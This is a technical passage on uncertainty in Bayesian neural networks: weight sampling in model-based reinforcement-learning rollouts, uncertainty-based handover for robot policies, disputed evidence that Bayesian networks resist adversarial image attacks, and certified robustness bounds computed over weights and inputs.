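Particle methods leave a choice that can matter more than the shape of the distribution. The computer can draw new weights from the posterior at every step of a rollout, or draw them once and keep them to the end. A model with one weight shows the difference:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+w,\qquad w\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.1^2)$$

Let $x$ be a vehicle's sideways position in metres, starting at 0, and $w$ an unknown drift caused by slightly misaligned steering.

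| | Weight redrawn at each step | Weight drawn once |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation after 1 step | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After 10 steps | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| After 50 steps | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| Chance of being more than 2 metres to the right after 50 steps | 0.2% | 34% |

Errors redrawn at each step partly cancel, so the spread grows with the square root of the number of steps. A fixed error pushes the vehicle the same way every time, so the spread grows in proportion to the number of steps. Misaligned steering is a fixed error, so 34% is the right answer here. The first column would be right for gusts of wind, which do change from moment to moment. Treating the unknown misalignment as noise makes this vehicle look more than a hundred times safer than it is.

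The two versions make identical predictions one step ahead, so a calibration test on single steps cannot distinguish them, however large it is. To tell them apart, an engineer has to compare whole predicted trajectories with real ones.

A policy that reacts to the state can remove most of the difference. If the driver corrects half the deviation at each step, the model becomes $x_{k+1}=0.5x_k+w$. The spread then settles at 0.12 metres with redrawn weights and 0.20 metres with fixed ones, and the vehicle practically never gets two metres off course in either version.

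Redrawing the weights at every step can also exaggerate a danger. Suppose one of ten equally probable weight settings predicts that a robot falls over at its first step, while the other nine predict that it never falls. With fixed weights, the chance of a fall is 10%, however long the robot walks. If the weights are redrawn, the robot has a new 10% chance of falling at every step, so its chance of falling within 50 steps is 99.5%. A probability computed with redrawn weights can therefore be too low or too high when the system's dynamics stay the same.

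A proof about trajectories depends on how the model samples its weights over time. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) prove lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal safely. Their model redraws its weights at every step, which they describe as common in the literature.

### Deep PILCO, noisy inputs and PETS

Three algorithms from 2016 to 2018 handle the choice differently. PILCO, an earlier method, learned the dynamics with a Gaussian process and used moment matching. It needed very few trials but ignored the connection between model errors at successive steps, and so underestimated uncertainty later in the rollout. In 2016, Gal and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a network that uses Monte Carlo dropout. Their version, Deep PILCO, predicts a trajectory as follows:

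1. Draw $K$ starting states (the particles) and one weight setting for each. With dropout, this means one fixed pattern of switched-off units per particle.
2. Push each particle one step through its own network.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the $K$ outputs.
4. Draw $K$ new particles from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the end of the rollout.

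Step 1 keeps the weights fixed, which should let errors accumulate, but step 4 gives every particle a random new position, regardless of where its own network had moved it. In the drift example, a particle with a strong drift to the right could be placed on the left after each step. With many particles, the spread after 50 steps would be 0.71 metres, the same as with redrawn weights.

Gal and colleagues nevertheless found the Gaussian step crucial. When predictions split, which is often an early sign of losing control, the wide Gaussian covers many high-cost states, so the optimiser avoids policies that cause splits. Their main test was to swing up a pendulum hanging from a cart and balance it. Deep PILCO matched PILCO's cost within 26 trials and then reached an average cost of 0.3 over four runs, compared with PILCO's 0.4. The Gaussian step therefore helped find a good policy for this task,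 although it would give a poor estimate of the chance of a slow drift.

*Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016) uses a BNN with an extra random input $z$, which stands for unmeasured influences such as gusts of wind on a boat. The algorithm draws the weights once per rollout and does not refit the particles, so uncertainty about the dynamics persists through the whole trajectory. It draws a new $z$ and new output noise at every step. It then adds up the costs, averages the total over many rollouts, and adjusts the policy by gradient descent.

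They fitted the posterior with a variant of VI that has a setting $\alpha$. Values near 0 give ordinary VI, while with values of 1 or more the fitted Gaussian tends to cover the whole posterior instead of a single peak. They tested the policies on three problems. In Wet-Chicken, a canoeist gets more reward the closer the boat is to a waterfall, but has to start again after going over. The second problem used data from a real gas turbine, and the third was a simulator of industrial control. The table gives average rewards (higher is better):

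| Dynamics model | Wet-Chicken | Gas turbine | Industrial simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −2.71 | −0.65 | −183.5 |
| Gaussian process | −3.05 | −0.64 | −285.2 |
| BNN, ordinary VI | −2.67 | −0.45 | −180.2 |
| BNN, $\alpha=0.5$ | −2.37 | −0.41 | −174.2 |
| BNN, $\alpha=1$ | −2.42 | −0.55 | −171.1 |

On Wet-Chicken, the best BNN's policy scored close to a reference policy's −2.34. On the first two problems, the ordinary network predicted the next state with the lowest squared error but produced a much worse policy, because its predictions left out the pattern of the randomness. The turbine result is weaker evidence than it may sound, because Depeweg and colleagues tested the policies only in a simulation, using a second network trained on the turbine's data.

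Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, compared redrawn and fixed models directly. Their method, PETS, trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the data. Each network outputs a mean and variance for the next state. PETS then simulates many candidate sequences of actions with 20 particles each and concentrates the search around the sequences with the highest average reward. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and PETS then plans again from the state the robot actually reaches.

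In the variant TS1, each particle picks one of the five networks at random at every step. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same network throughout, which also lets an engineer split the variance of whole trajectories into the parts due to ignorance and noise.

PETS reached about the same performance as PPO, a leading method that learns without a dynamics model, in fewer than 100 trials on each of four simulated tasks. On the half-cheetah task, which involves a running robot, it needed 125 times less data than PPO. The choice of network mattered more than the method of propagating uncertainty. Networks that represented both noise and ignorance did best on every task except the simplest, while the more advanced propagation methods brought only minor improvements. Moment matching was competitive on simple tasks but unreliable on half-cheetah.

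The choice between redrawn and fixed weights can still matter for safety. PETS replans from the real state at every step, and this feedback reduces the difference between the two, as in the steering example. The experiments also measured average reward, which a rare crash changes little. Five networks are too few to estimate the probability of rare crashes. Even if the networks were faithful draws from the posterior, a weight setting with posterior probability 0.03 would be absent from all five about 86% of the time.

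### Cutting rollouts short

Many researchers now stop a rollout when the networks disagree too much. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies policies made robust to changed dynamics, ends a rollout once the ensemble's variance passes a threshold. Without that rule, the new policy did worse than the one it was meant to improve, because it exploited errors in the model. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) removes the usual limit on the number of steps and relies on the threshold alone. The threshold is a quantile of the uncertainties in the training data, so rollouts stay long wherever the model has enough training data. Other methods let the rollout continue but steer the policy away from uncertain states. According to *UBP2* (2026), MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to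 the uncertainty, and UNISafe uses the uncertainty to build a safety filter.

Both truncation rules test the uncertainty of one state and action at a time, so they would not detect the problem with the drifting vehicle, whose one-step uncertainty is 0.1 metres everywhere. A threshold below 0.1 metres would end every rollout immediately, and one above it would never end any, even when the position had become uncertain by five metres.

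Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, use truncation while training the dynamics model itself. Their network has one shared core and five output heads, and the variance between the heads' predictions serves as the uncertainty. After a warm-up, they record how large this variance is two steps ahead and stop later rollouts when it reaches that level, though never before step 4 or after step 32. As the model improves, the rollouts get longer by themselves. These are the results for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, on simulated data (averages of three runs):

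| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Total rollout steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Stopped by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive rule used 72% fewer steps than rollouts of constant length 32. Short rollouts of constant length used 66% fewer and had the lowest error over 32 steps, so most of the saving does not depend on measuring uncertainty. The adaptive rule's advantage appears over 160 steps. When Monte Carlo dropout replaced the five heads, the rule had a clear effect only at a dropout rate of 0.8. The heads share most of the network, so an error in the shared core may not make them disagree.

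### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action policies take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements directly, without a separate dynamics model to roll out. Keller and colleagues asked how such a policy could recognise situations that its training did not cover. The usual answer is to train at least two policies and measure their disagreement. They instead computed a score from a single policy, SmolVLA, using its embeddings, the internal vectors into which it converts each situation. For a new embedding $z$ and the embeddings $Z$ of the training demonstrations, the score is

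$$u(z)=k(z,z)-k(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

Here $k$ measures similarity, from 1 for identical embeddings towards 0 for distant ones, $K_{ZZ}$ holds the similarities among the demonstrations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The score is near 0 at a demonstration and near 1 far from all of them. With one demonstration and a similarity of 0.5, it is about 0.75. The score is the variance of a Gaussian process on the embeddings, so it is Bayesian, but it does not come from a posterior over the policy's weights.

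The tests used ten simulated household tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO-10, with 50 starting situations each, and three separately trained sets of policies. At first, the policy's training covered only three of the ten tasks. A stronger policy, trained on all ten, stood in for a human supervisor. It succeeded in 78–81% of its attempts, against 24% for the weaker policy at the start and 47–53% after it had received further demonstrations. Keller and colleagues ranked the situations by uncertainty and handed the most uncertain ones to the supervisor:

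| Score | Policies needed | Correlation with task failure | Handover score | Share kept by the weaker policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, vision-language part | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 26% |
| Variance, action part | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 30% |
| Disagreement between movement predictions | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 21% |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | none | 0.82 | 0.52 | 32% |

The handover score is 0 for a random order and 1 for the best order in hindsight. The last column gives the coverage at which the combined success rate stays within two percentage points of the supervisor's. The single-policy scores did about as well as the two-policy ensemble and needed much less computation. On a graphics processor, scoring 500 situations took 0.8 minutes with the vision-language score and 38.8 minutes with the ensemble.

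In the last row, counting how often each task appeared in training worked at least as well as any measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty scores are still useful because nobody can count demonstrations of an entirely new task, but the benchmark mostly tests whether they can be used to identify untrained tasks. Within a single task, after the further demonstrations, the best handover score was only 0.11. Chance limited how well any score could do there, because 44% of the variation in outcomes came from repeated attempts at the same starting situation.

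Keller and colleagues therefore altered the inputs, for instance by rewording the instruction or blacking out the wrist camera, and used a supervisor trained on such changes. The handover scores within tasks rose to 0.46 for the action part and 0.40 for the ensemble. However, mild image noise raised the uncertainty without reducing success, and when something hid the target object, the supervisor did nine percentage points worse than the policy it replaced.

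One alteration, a constant three-centimetre error in the robot's reported hand position, resembles the misaligned steering. The vision-language score could not distinguish the altered inputs from normal ones, and the action score and the ensemble did only slightly better than chance. A separate score computed from the position readings alone detected the error every time.

All of these handovers took place before the robot moved. Keller and colleagues also altered inputs partway through a task and found that the scores usually rose, but did not test whether an alarm would come early enough to prevent a failure or how often it would be false. False alarms add up over a sequence, as errors do. If a score wrongly triggered an alarm in 1% of steps, independently each time, it would interrupt about 40% of 50-step tasks.

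## Whether weight uncertainty protects against adversarial inputs

Keller and colleagues altered their robots' inputs without trying to defeat the policy. An attacker chooses the alteration that does the most damage, and can also choose one that keeps the uncertainty score low. Since about 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether a BNN resists such attacks without special training.

Weight uncertainty could protect against adversarial inputs if adversarial images contain patterns that training images rarely contain. The training data would then not determine how a network should respond to those patterns, so the networks in the posterior should disagree, and their disagreement should reveal the attack.

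Weight uncertainty protects well against adversarial inputs in a favourable case. Suppose 100 pixels at the edge of the image are mid-grey, coded as 0, in every training image. The weights on these pixels keep their prior distribution, like those on the corner pixel in the discussion of changed inputs. Suppose also that each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and feeds directly into the score for "obstacle". An image with a score of 4 has an obstacle probability of 0.98. An attacker who knows one of the networks can change each edge pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers that network's score. Its score then falls by about 8, and its obstacle probability drops to 0.02.

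The other networks have unrelated weights on those pixels, so the same change moves their scores up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average obstacle probability falls only to 0.97. Larger changes would bring the average closer to 0.5 but never below it, and the networks would disagree more.

But every network that fits the data has learned to use the pixels that show the obstacle. Changing those pixels can therefore move all the networks' scores in the same direction, and averaging does not cancel that shift.

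### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how small changes to the pixels would affect the loss. Against a BNN, an attacker can average this gradient over the posterior:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[\nabla_x\,\ell(x,w)\big]$$

Here $\ell(x,w)$ is the loss of the network with weights $w$ on input $x$. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, prove that this average vanishes in a certain limit, even if the gradients of the individual networks do not. They assume that realistic inputs fill only a small part of the space of all possible inputs. If $M$ is the set of realistic inputs, the argument runs as follows:

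1. A network that is right everywhere on $M$ has zero loss there, so moving along $M$ does not change the loss. Any gradient that helps an attacker must point away from $M$.
2. For every infinitely wide network with zero loss, there is another with the same loss and the opposite gradient away from $M$. The two gradients cancel if the posterior gives them equal weight. In 2020, Carbone and colleagues could only conjecture that this happens.
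3. An infinitely wide network with independent Gaussian priors on its weights behaves like a Gaussian process. Its average output is a weighted sum of the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs:

$$\bar f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

4. Suppose that $M$ is a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, and that the similarity depends on the dot product, $k(x,x_i)=g(x\cdot x_i)$. In any direction $v$ at right angles to $M$, the slope of the average output is

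$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)=0$$

because every training input lies in $M$, which makes each $v\cdot x_i$ zero. For fully connected networks, the similarity also depends on the lengths of $x$ and $x_i$. This adds a term containing $v\cdot x$, which is zero as well if $x$ lies in $M$. A similar proof covers classification with two classes.

The fourth step holds for any number of training examples. The theorem assumes unlimited data only to remove the gradient along $M$, since a network trained on finite data can still make mistakes on realistic inputs.

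The other assumptions are stricter. The network must be infinitely wide, the posterior must be exact, and $M$ must be a linear subspace. The last requirement suits images poorly, because a linear subspace that contains two photographs also contains their sum, and two superimposed road scenes are not a realistic road scene. The smallest subspace that contains all the training images may include almost every direction in pixel space, which would leave few directions for the theorem to cover. Bortolussi and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that the cancellation also holds approximately for curved sets, because with many similarity functions only nearby training inputs affect a prediction.

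The theorem also applies only to gradients at points on $M$. A multi-step attack soon leaves $M$, and the average gradient elsewhere need not be zero. Even on $M$, some attacks use only the sign of each gradient component. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that such an attack could succeed with a tiny gradient if its signs were informative. They also acknowledge that the individual gradients still vary, so the protection exists only on average.

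### Experiments in favour

The experiments test how much of this survives in networks of ordinary size. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) give the figures in the preprint of the same paper. They first used a problem with two inputs in which all the data lie on the line $x_1=x_2$. The table shows the average slope at right angles to that line, with an assumed measurement noise of 0.1 for HMC:

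| Hidden units | HMC | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.113 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.054 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.048 | 0.123 |

The slope shrinks with width, as the theorem suggests, and is much smaller for HMC. It also shrinks under ordinary training, so some of the effect does not require a posterior.

They then attacked image classifiers with 512 hidden units, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. "Resisted" is the share of test images on which a many-step gradient attack failed:

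| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST resisted | Fashion accuracy | Fashion resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 33.4% | 89.1% | 41.0% |
| VI | 97.4% | 50.8% | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 63.9% |

The HMC networks resisted most attacks but were less accurate on unaltered images. In a larger comparison of more than 1,000 networks, however, the more accurate HMC networks tended to be more robust as well, while ordinary networks showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Networks trained with VI also seemed to show this trade-off, but less strongly than ordinary networks.

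BNNs also did better against an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone. But Bortolussi and colleagues chose the attack strength separately for each training method, which makes comparisons between methods harder to interpret.

### Errors in the code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind several claims that BNNs are naturally robust, including those of the 2020 paper and the 2022 preprint. They found three problems that made the attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST too weak:

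- The code averaged the gradients of the individual networks. A stronger attack uses the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, since that prediction is the BNN's actual answer.
- Some scores were so large that the softmax overflowed numerically. The computed gradient was then zero for many images, and the attack had no direction to follow.
- The code applied the softmax twice, because standard attack software expects raw scores and a BNN outputs probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23.

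They corrected these errors and attacked the MNIST networks again, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. The table shows accuracy under attack:

| Method | One step, as first reported | One step, corrected | Many steps, as first reported | Many steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| VI | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The best-known evidence that uncertainty can reveal attacks had similar flaws. In 2018, Smith and Gal used Monte Carlo dropout on photographs of cats and dogs and reported that epistemic uncertainty could help detect adversarial images. Their comparison included images with random noise, but according to Feng and colleagues, the code clipped the pixel values of these noisy images to between 0 and 1 on a scale that ran to 255. This made the noisy images nearly identical and gave them very low uncertainty, so the attacked images looked easy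 to detect. The code also left one type of layer in training mode, so the detector may have exploited statistics of whole batches of images. After the corrections, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

Two other papers, both from 2021, had related problems. In one, the code attacked a single randomly chosen network instead of the average. The other proposed a way to train BNNs for certified robustness and reported that HMC networks kept about 40% accuracy on attacked Fashion-MNIST images. Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at around 6%.

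### New attacks on three tasks

Feng and colleagues then trained their own BNNs with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, VI with independent Gaussians, and function-space VI, which fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole model and can draw networks from its posterior. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These limits are common, partly because they make ordinary networks fail completely.

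The first task was plain classification. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after a 40-step attack. The CIFAR-10 column shows results for ResNet-18, a network too large for HMC.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% → 0.6% | 92.3% → 6.7% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% → 0.5% | 93.0% → 5.4% | 94.1% → 4.2% |
| VI, independent Gaussians | 99.2% → 0.6% | 92.6% → 5.5% | 94.8% → 5.3% |
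| Function-space VI | 99.3% → 0.6% | 92.6% → 5.5% | 93.5% → 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% → 1.1% | 92.3% → 8.0% | 93.5% → 4.7% |

Random guessing would achieve 10%. The BNNs did no better than the ordinary networks, and smaller perturbations produced no significant difference either.

A BNN could still be useful if it were uncertain about the images it gets wrong. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain ones, as in selective prediction. They averaged the accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. By their calculation, a perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that rejected all the clean images first 12.5%.

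The third task was to detect unfamiliar images, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier or photographs of house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Here the attacker altered only the unfamiliar images, to make the model less uncertain about them. The table shows some of the results for both detection tasks, measured in the same way:

| Dataset and method | Attacked images, attack on accuracy only | Attacked images, attack on accuracy and uncertainty | Unfamiliar images, no attack | Unfamiliar images, attack on uncertainty |
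|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 35.3% | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 47.7% | 41.3% | 77.6% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 22.9% | 19.7% | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space VI | 20.8% | 20.1% | 80.5% | 15.2% |

With the approximate methods, the detectors rejected clean or familiar images and kept attacked or unfamiliar ones. Even an attack aimed only at reducing accuracy had this effect, probably because it keeps raising the loss after the predicted class has changed, which pushes the averaged prediction towards near-certainty in a wrong class. Weak attacks can hide this problem. After a single-step attack, the models were still more uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones, so testing only that attack would have suggested that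 detection works.

HMC did better than the other methods on both detection tasks. For attacked MNIST images, it stayed above the 50% expected from a random detector. This does not fit the paper's general statement that every method came close to the minimum. A more accurate posterior may therefore help, but the protection was weak on MNIST and absent on Fashion-MNIST.

### What the critique leaves standing

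Bortolussi and colleagues proved that the gradient vanishes for an infinitely wide network with an exact posterior and data in a linear subspace. Feng and colleagues say they do not dispute this theorem. They show that the early experiments did not demonstrate this protection in practical networks, and that several BNNs of practical size lack it.

Their HMC results are weaker evidence about exact posteriors than HMC's reputation suggests. For MNIST, they trained on only 10,000 images, discarded the first 100 weight settings and kept the next 100, with 20 steps for each. Izmailov and colleagues used over 3,000 times as many steps per setting. The short chains may have missed much of the posterior, and longer chains might have made the networks more robust. Feng and colleagues leave open how robust larger networks trained with HMC would be. Even if those networks were robust, that would be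 little help to an engineer who has to use an approximation that needs less computation.

The two sets of experiments also used different attack strengths. The critique's main tests allowed changes of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, two to three times as large as those in the preprint's comparison, so they do not directly refute the figure of 86.4% for HMC on MNIST. But the errors in the code and the lack of any clear advantage for BNNs at smaller perturbations give reason to doubt that figure. The journal version still presents BNNs as more robust than ordinary networks, but it was accepted in March 2024, before the critique appeared, so it is not a reply.

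### Changing the uncertainty and keeping the label

An attack can also do damage without changing the predicted class. In the braking example, the averaged obstacle probability is 0.145, so the predicted class is "clear", but the vehicle stops because the probability is above the threshold of 1/21. Suppose an attacker alters the image so that network C gives an obstacle probability of 0.11 instead of 0.60, while the outputs of A and B do not change. The average falls to 0.047, just below the threshold, and the vehicle continues. This attack would be counted as a failure in a test that checks only whether the predicted class changed.

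Attacks on uncertainty estimates predate the dispute over the code. In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv attacked ordinary networks and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, making them more uncertain about images they classified correctly and less uncertain about those they got wrong. According to Feng and colleagues, this attack requires the true labels, which an attacker may not have. Their own attack on uncertainty does not require the true labels.

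Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, describe a more general method. The attacker chooses a target for any average computed from the posterior predictive, such as the mean, the expected loss of an action or the entropy, then searches the permitted inputs for one that brings the average as close as possible to that target. Another version targets the whole distribution, so the attacker can choose both the prediction and how certain it appears. The method needs only samples from the model's predictions and their gradients, so it also works with approximate posteriors. Arce and colleagues report that it was notably effective against uncertainty estimates. They describe the robustness of Bayesian models as still under debate, but agree with the critique that it cannot be taken for granted.

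An attacker can also do harm by raising the uncertainty. If a vehicle alerts the driver whenever its networks disagree, the attacker can cause constant false alarms until the driver stops paying attention or turns the system off.

### Adding the attacker to the model

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, add a model of the attacker, which the standard posterior lacks. They describe the attacker by a distribution $p(x'\mid x,w)$, the probability that a clean input $x$ becomes the altered input $x'$. Given $x'$, the model averages over the clean inputs that could have produced it:

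$$p(y\mid x',\mathcal{D})\approx\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid x',w)}\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big]\Big]$$

An invented example shows how this changes a decision. Suppose a network correctly classifies all 1,000 unaltered road scenes in the calibration table, 217 of which contain an obstacle, but an attacker makes one in ten of the blocked roads look clear. About 2.7% of the scenes that look clear then contain an obstacle, and continuing still has the lower expected loss. If the attacker alters one in four, the share rises to 6.5%, and the vehicle should stop even when the road looks clear. The right decision therefore depends on an assumption about how many blocked roads the attacker alters, and driving data may not support that assumption.

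The method is also hard to compute, because its simplest form compares each new input with the entire training set, and for many realistic attacks no one can calculate $p(x'\mid x,w)$. Arce and colleagues therefore also offer a version that adds the attacker during training, a form of adversarial training. In their view, Bayesian methods are not guaranteed to be robust by themselves, so an engineer has to add one of these defences.

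A Bayesian neural network may therefore have low uncertainty under attack, and testing cannot rule this out. The HMC networks that appeared to keep 97% accuracy kept only 2.2% once the attack worked properly. The braking vehicle needs the kind of certificate described earlier, computed for the approximate posterior it uses. If the vehicle relies on a driver, the certificate must also show that the score stays high enough to trigger the handover. Feng and colleagues note that existing guarantees of this kind cover much smaller changes than standard attacks use. In the road-sign example, Wicker and colleagues proved their bound for changes of up to 2/255, while the attacks on CIFAR-10 used 8/255.

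## Computing certified bounds over weights and inputs together

A certificate for a BNN can account for the weights in two ways, which lead to different claims about the same input set $T$ and safe output set $S$. Wicker and colleagues define both and give an algorithm that computes bounds for each.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network gives a safe output for every input in $T$:

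$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)=P_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\big(\forall x\in T:\ f^w(x)\in S\big)$$

Decision robustness is about the single decision $\hat y(x)$ that the BNN makes from its averaged prediction:

$$\forall x\in T:\quad \hat y(x)\in S$$

Probabilistic robustness is a number between 0 and 1, while decision robustness either holds or fails.

In the first formula, "for all inputs" is inside the probability. It is as if someone drew a network from the posterior, showed it to an attacker, and let the attacker search $T$ for an input on which that particular network fails. With "for all inputs" outside the probability, the claim is weaker: at each input, a sampled network is probably safe. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, an earlier version of this work, give the relation between the two:

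$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)\ \le\ \inf_{x\in T}\,P_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\big(f^w(x)\in S\big)$$

The difference can be large. Suppose the posterior contains ten equally probable networks, and each misses the obstacle in a different one of ten altered images in $T$. At least nine of the ten networks are right on every image in $T$, so the right-hand side is 0.9. But every network fails on one image, so the probabilistic robustness is zero. The averaged decision can still be right on every image. If each network gives an obstacle probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the average never falls below 0.81.

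The opposite can also happen. Suppose there are two classes, and 60% of the posterior gives the correct one a probability of 0.55 throughout $T$, while the other 40% gives it 0.05. The probabilistic robustness is 0.6, but the average probability of the correct class is only 0.35, so the BNN chooses the wrong class.

A bound on probabilistic robustness can still give a lower bound on the average output. If an output cannot be negative, and a sampled network keeps it above $a$ throughout $T$ with probability $P_{\text{safe}}$, the average output is at least $a\,P_{\text{safe}}$ at every input in $T$. In the braking example, it would be enough to prove that half of the posterior gives an obstacle probability above 0.1 for every image in $T$. The averaged probability would then be at least 0.05, above the threshold of 1/21, so the vehicle would stop.

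The braking vehicle acts on an output averaged over networks, so it needs decision robustness. Probabilistic robustness suits a system that samples one network and acts on its output.

### From safe outputs to boxes of weights

Let $H$ be the set of all weight settings whose networks are safe on the whole of $T$. Probabilistic robustness is then simply the posterior probability of $H$. Nobody can compute $H$ exactly for a network of useful size, but the probability of any part of $H$ is a lower bound. The algorithm looks for such parts:

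1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior.
2. Widen it to a box by letting each weight vary by a chosen margin in both directions.
3. Propagate $T$ and the box through the layers together. This gives a range that contains every output of every network in the box, for every input in $T$.
4. Keep the box if the whole range lies in $S$.
5. Repeat, then add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes that were kept, without counting overlaps twice.

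The random draws only determine where the algorithm searches, so an unlucky draw makes the bound looser but never wrong. Statistical guarantees, such as those in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), instead have a small chance of being false.

For an upper bound, the algorithm looks for boxes in which every network is unsafe. It attacks the sampled network to find one input in $T$ that makes the network fail, then propagates that input together with the box. If all the resulting outputs lie outside $S$, every network in the box fails on that input, and the algorithm can subtract the box's probability from 1.

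Step 5 requires the posterior probability of a box. If VI has given each weight an independent Gaussian with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the probability of a box with limits $l_j$ and $u_j$ is a product over the weights:

$$P(\text{box})=\prod_{j}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$.

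A network with one weight, $f^w(x)=wx$, is small enough to check by hand. Let $w$ have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, let $x$ lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and let an output be safe if it is at most 1.3. The worst input for a positive weight is $x=1.1$, so a network is safe exactly when $w\le1.3/1.1$, or about 1.182. The true probabilistic robustness is therefore $\Phi(1.818)$, or 0.965. Three boxes come close to it:

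| Box for $w$ | Largest output | Probability of the box | Lower bound so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 1.15 | 1.265 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| 1.15 to 1.18 | 1.298 | 0.031 | 0.897 |
| 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.935 | 0.067 | 0.964 |

A box from 0.85 to 1.20 would have added nothing, because its largest output is 1.32 and it therefore fails the check, even though nearly all the networks in it are safe. Wider boxes hold more probability but fail the check more often.

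The upper bound uses the box of weights from 1.19 to 1.50, which is unsafe because all its outputs at $x=1.1$ are at least 1.309. Subtracting this box's probability of 0.029 from 1 gives the upper bound, so the true value lies between 0.964 and 0.971. The averaged decision is easier to check because the average output is $x$ itself. Since $x$ never exceeds 1.1 in $T$, the averaged decision is safe throughout $T$, even though about 3% of the networks are not.

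### Propagating two ranges at once

In an ordinary network, each layer multiplies uncertain inputs by known weights. Here both are uncertain. If a weight $w$ lies between $w^L$ and $w^U$, and the number $z$ that it multiplies lies between $z^L$ and $z^U$, the extremes of the product are always at the corners:

$$wz\in\big[\min C,\ \max C\big],\qquad C=\{w^Lz^L,\;w^Lz^U,\;w^Uz^L,\;w^Uz^U\}$$

Bounding the product of a weight and an input requires all four combinations of their endpoints, because the signs can differ. For a weight between −1 and 2 and an input between −3 and 1, the four results are 3, −1, −6 and 2, so the product ranges from −6 to 3.

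Interval bound propagation adds up these ranges for all the inputs to a unit, then adds the range of the bias. If the unit's activation function never decreases, as with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, applying it to both ends of the summed range gives the range passed to the next layer. The computer repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output.

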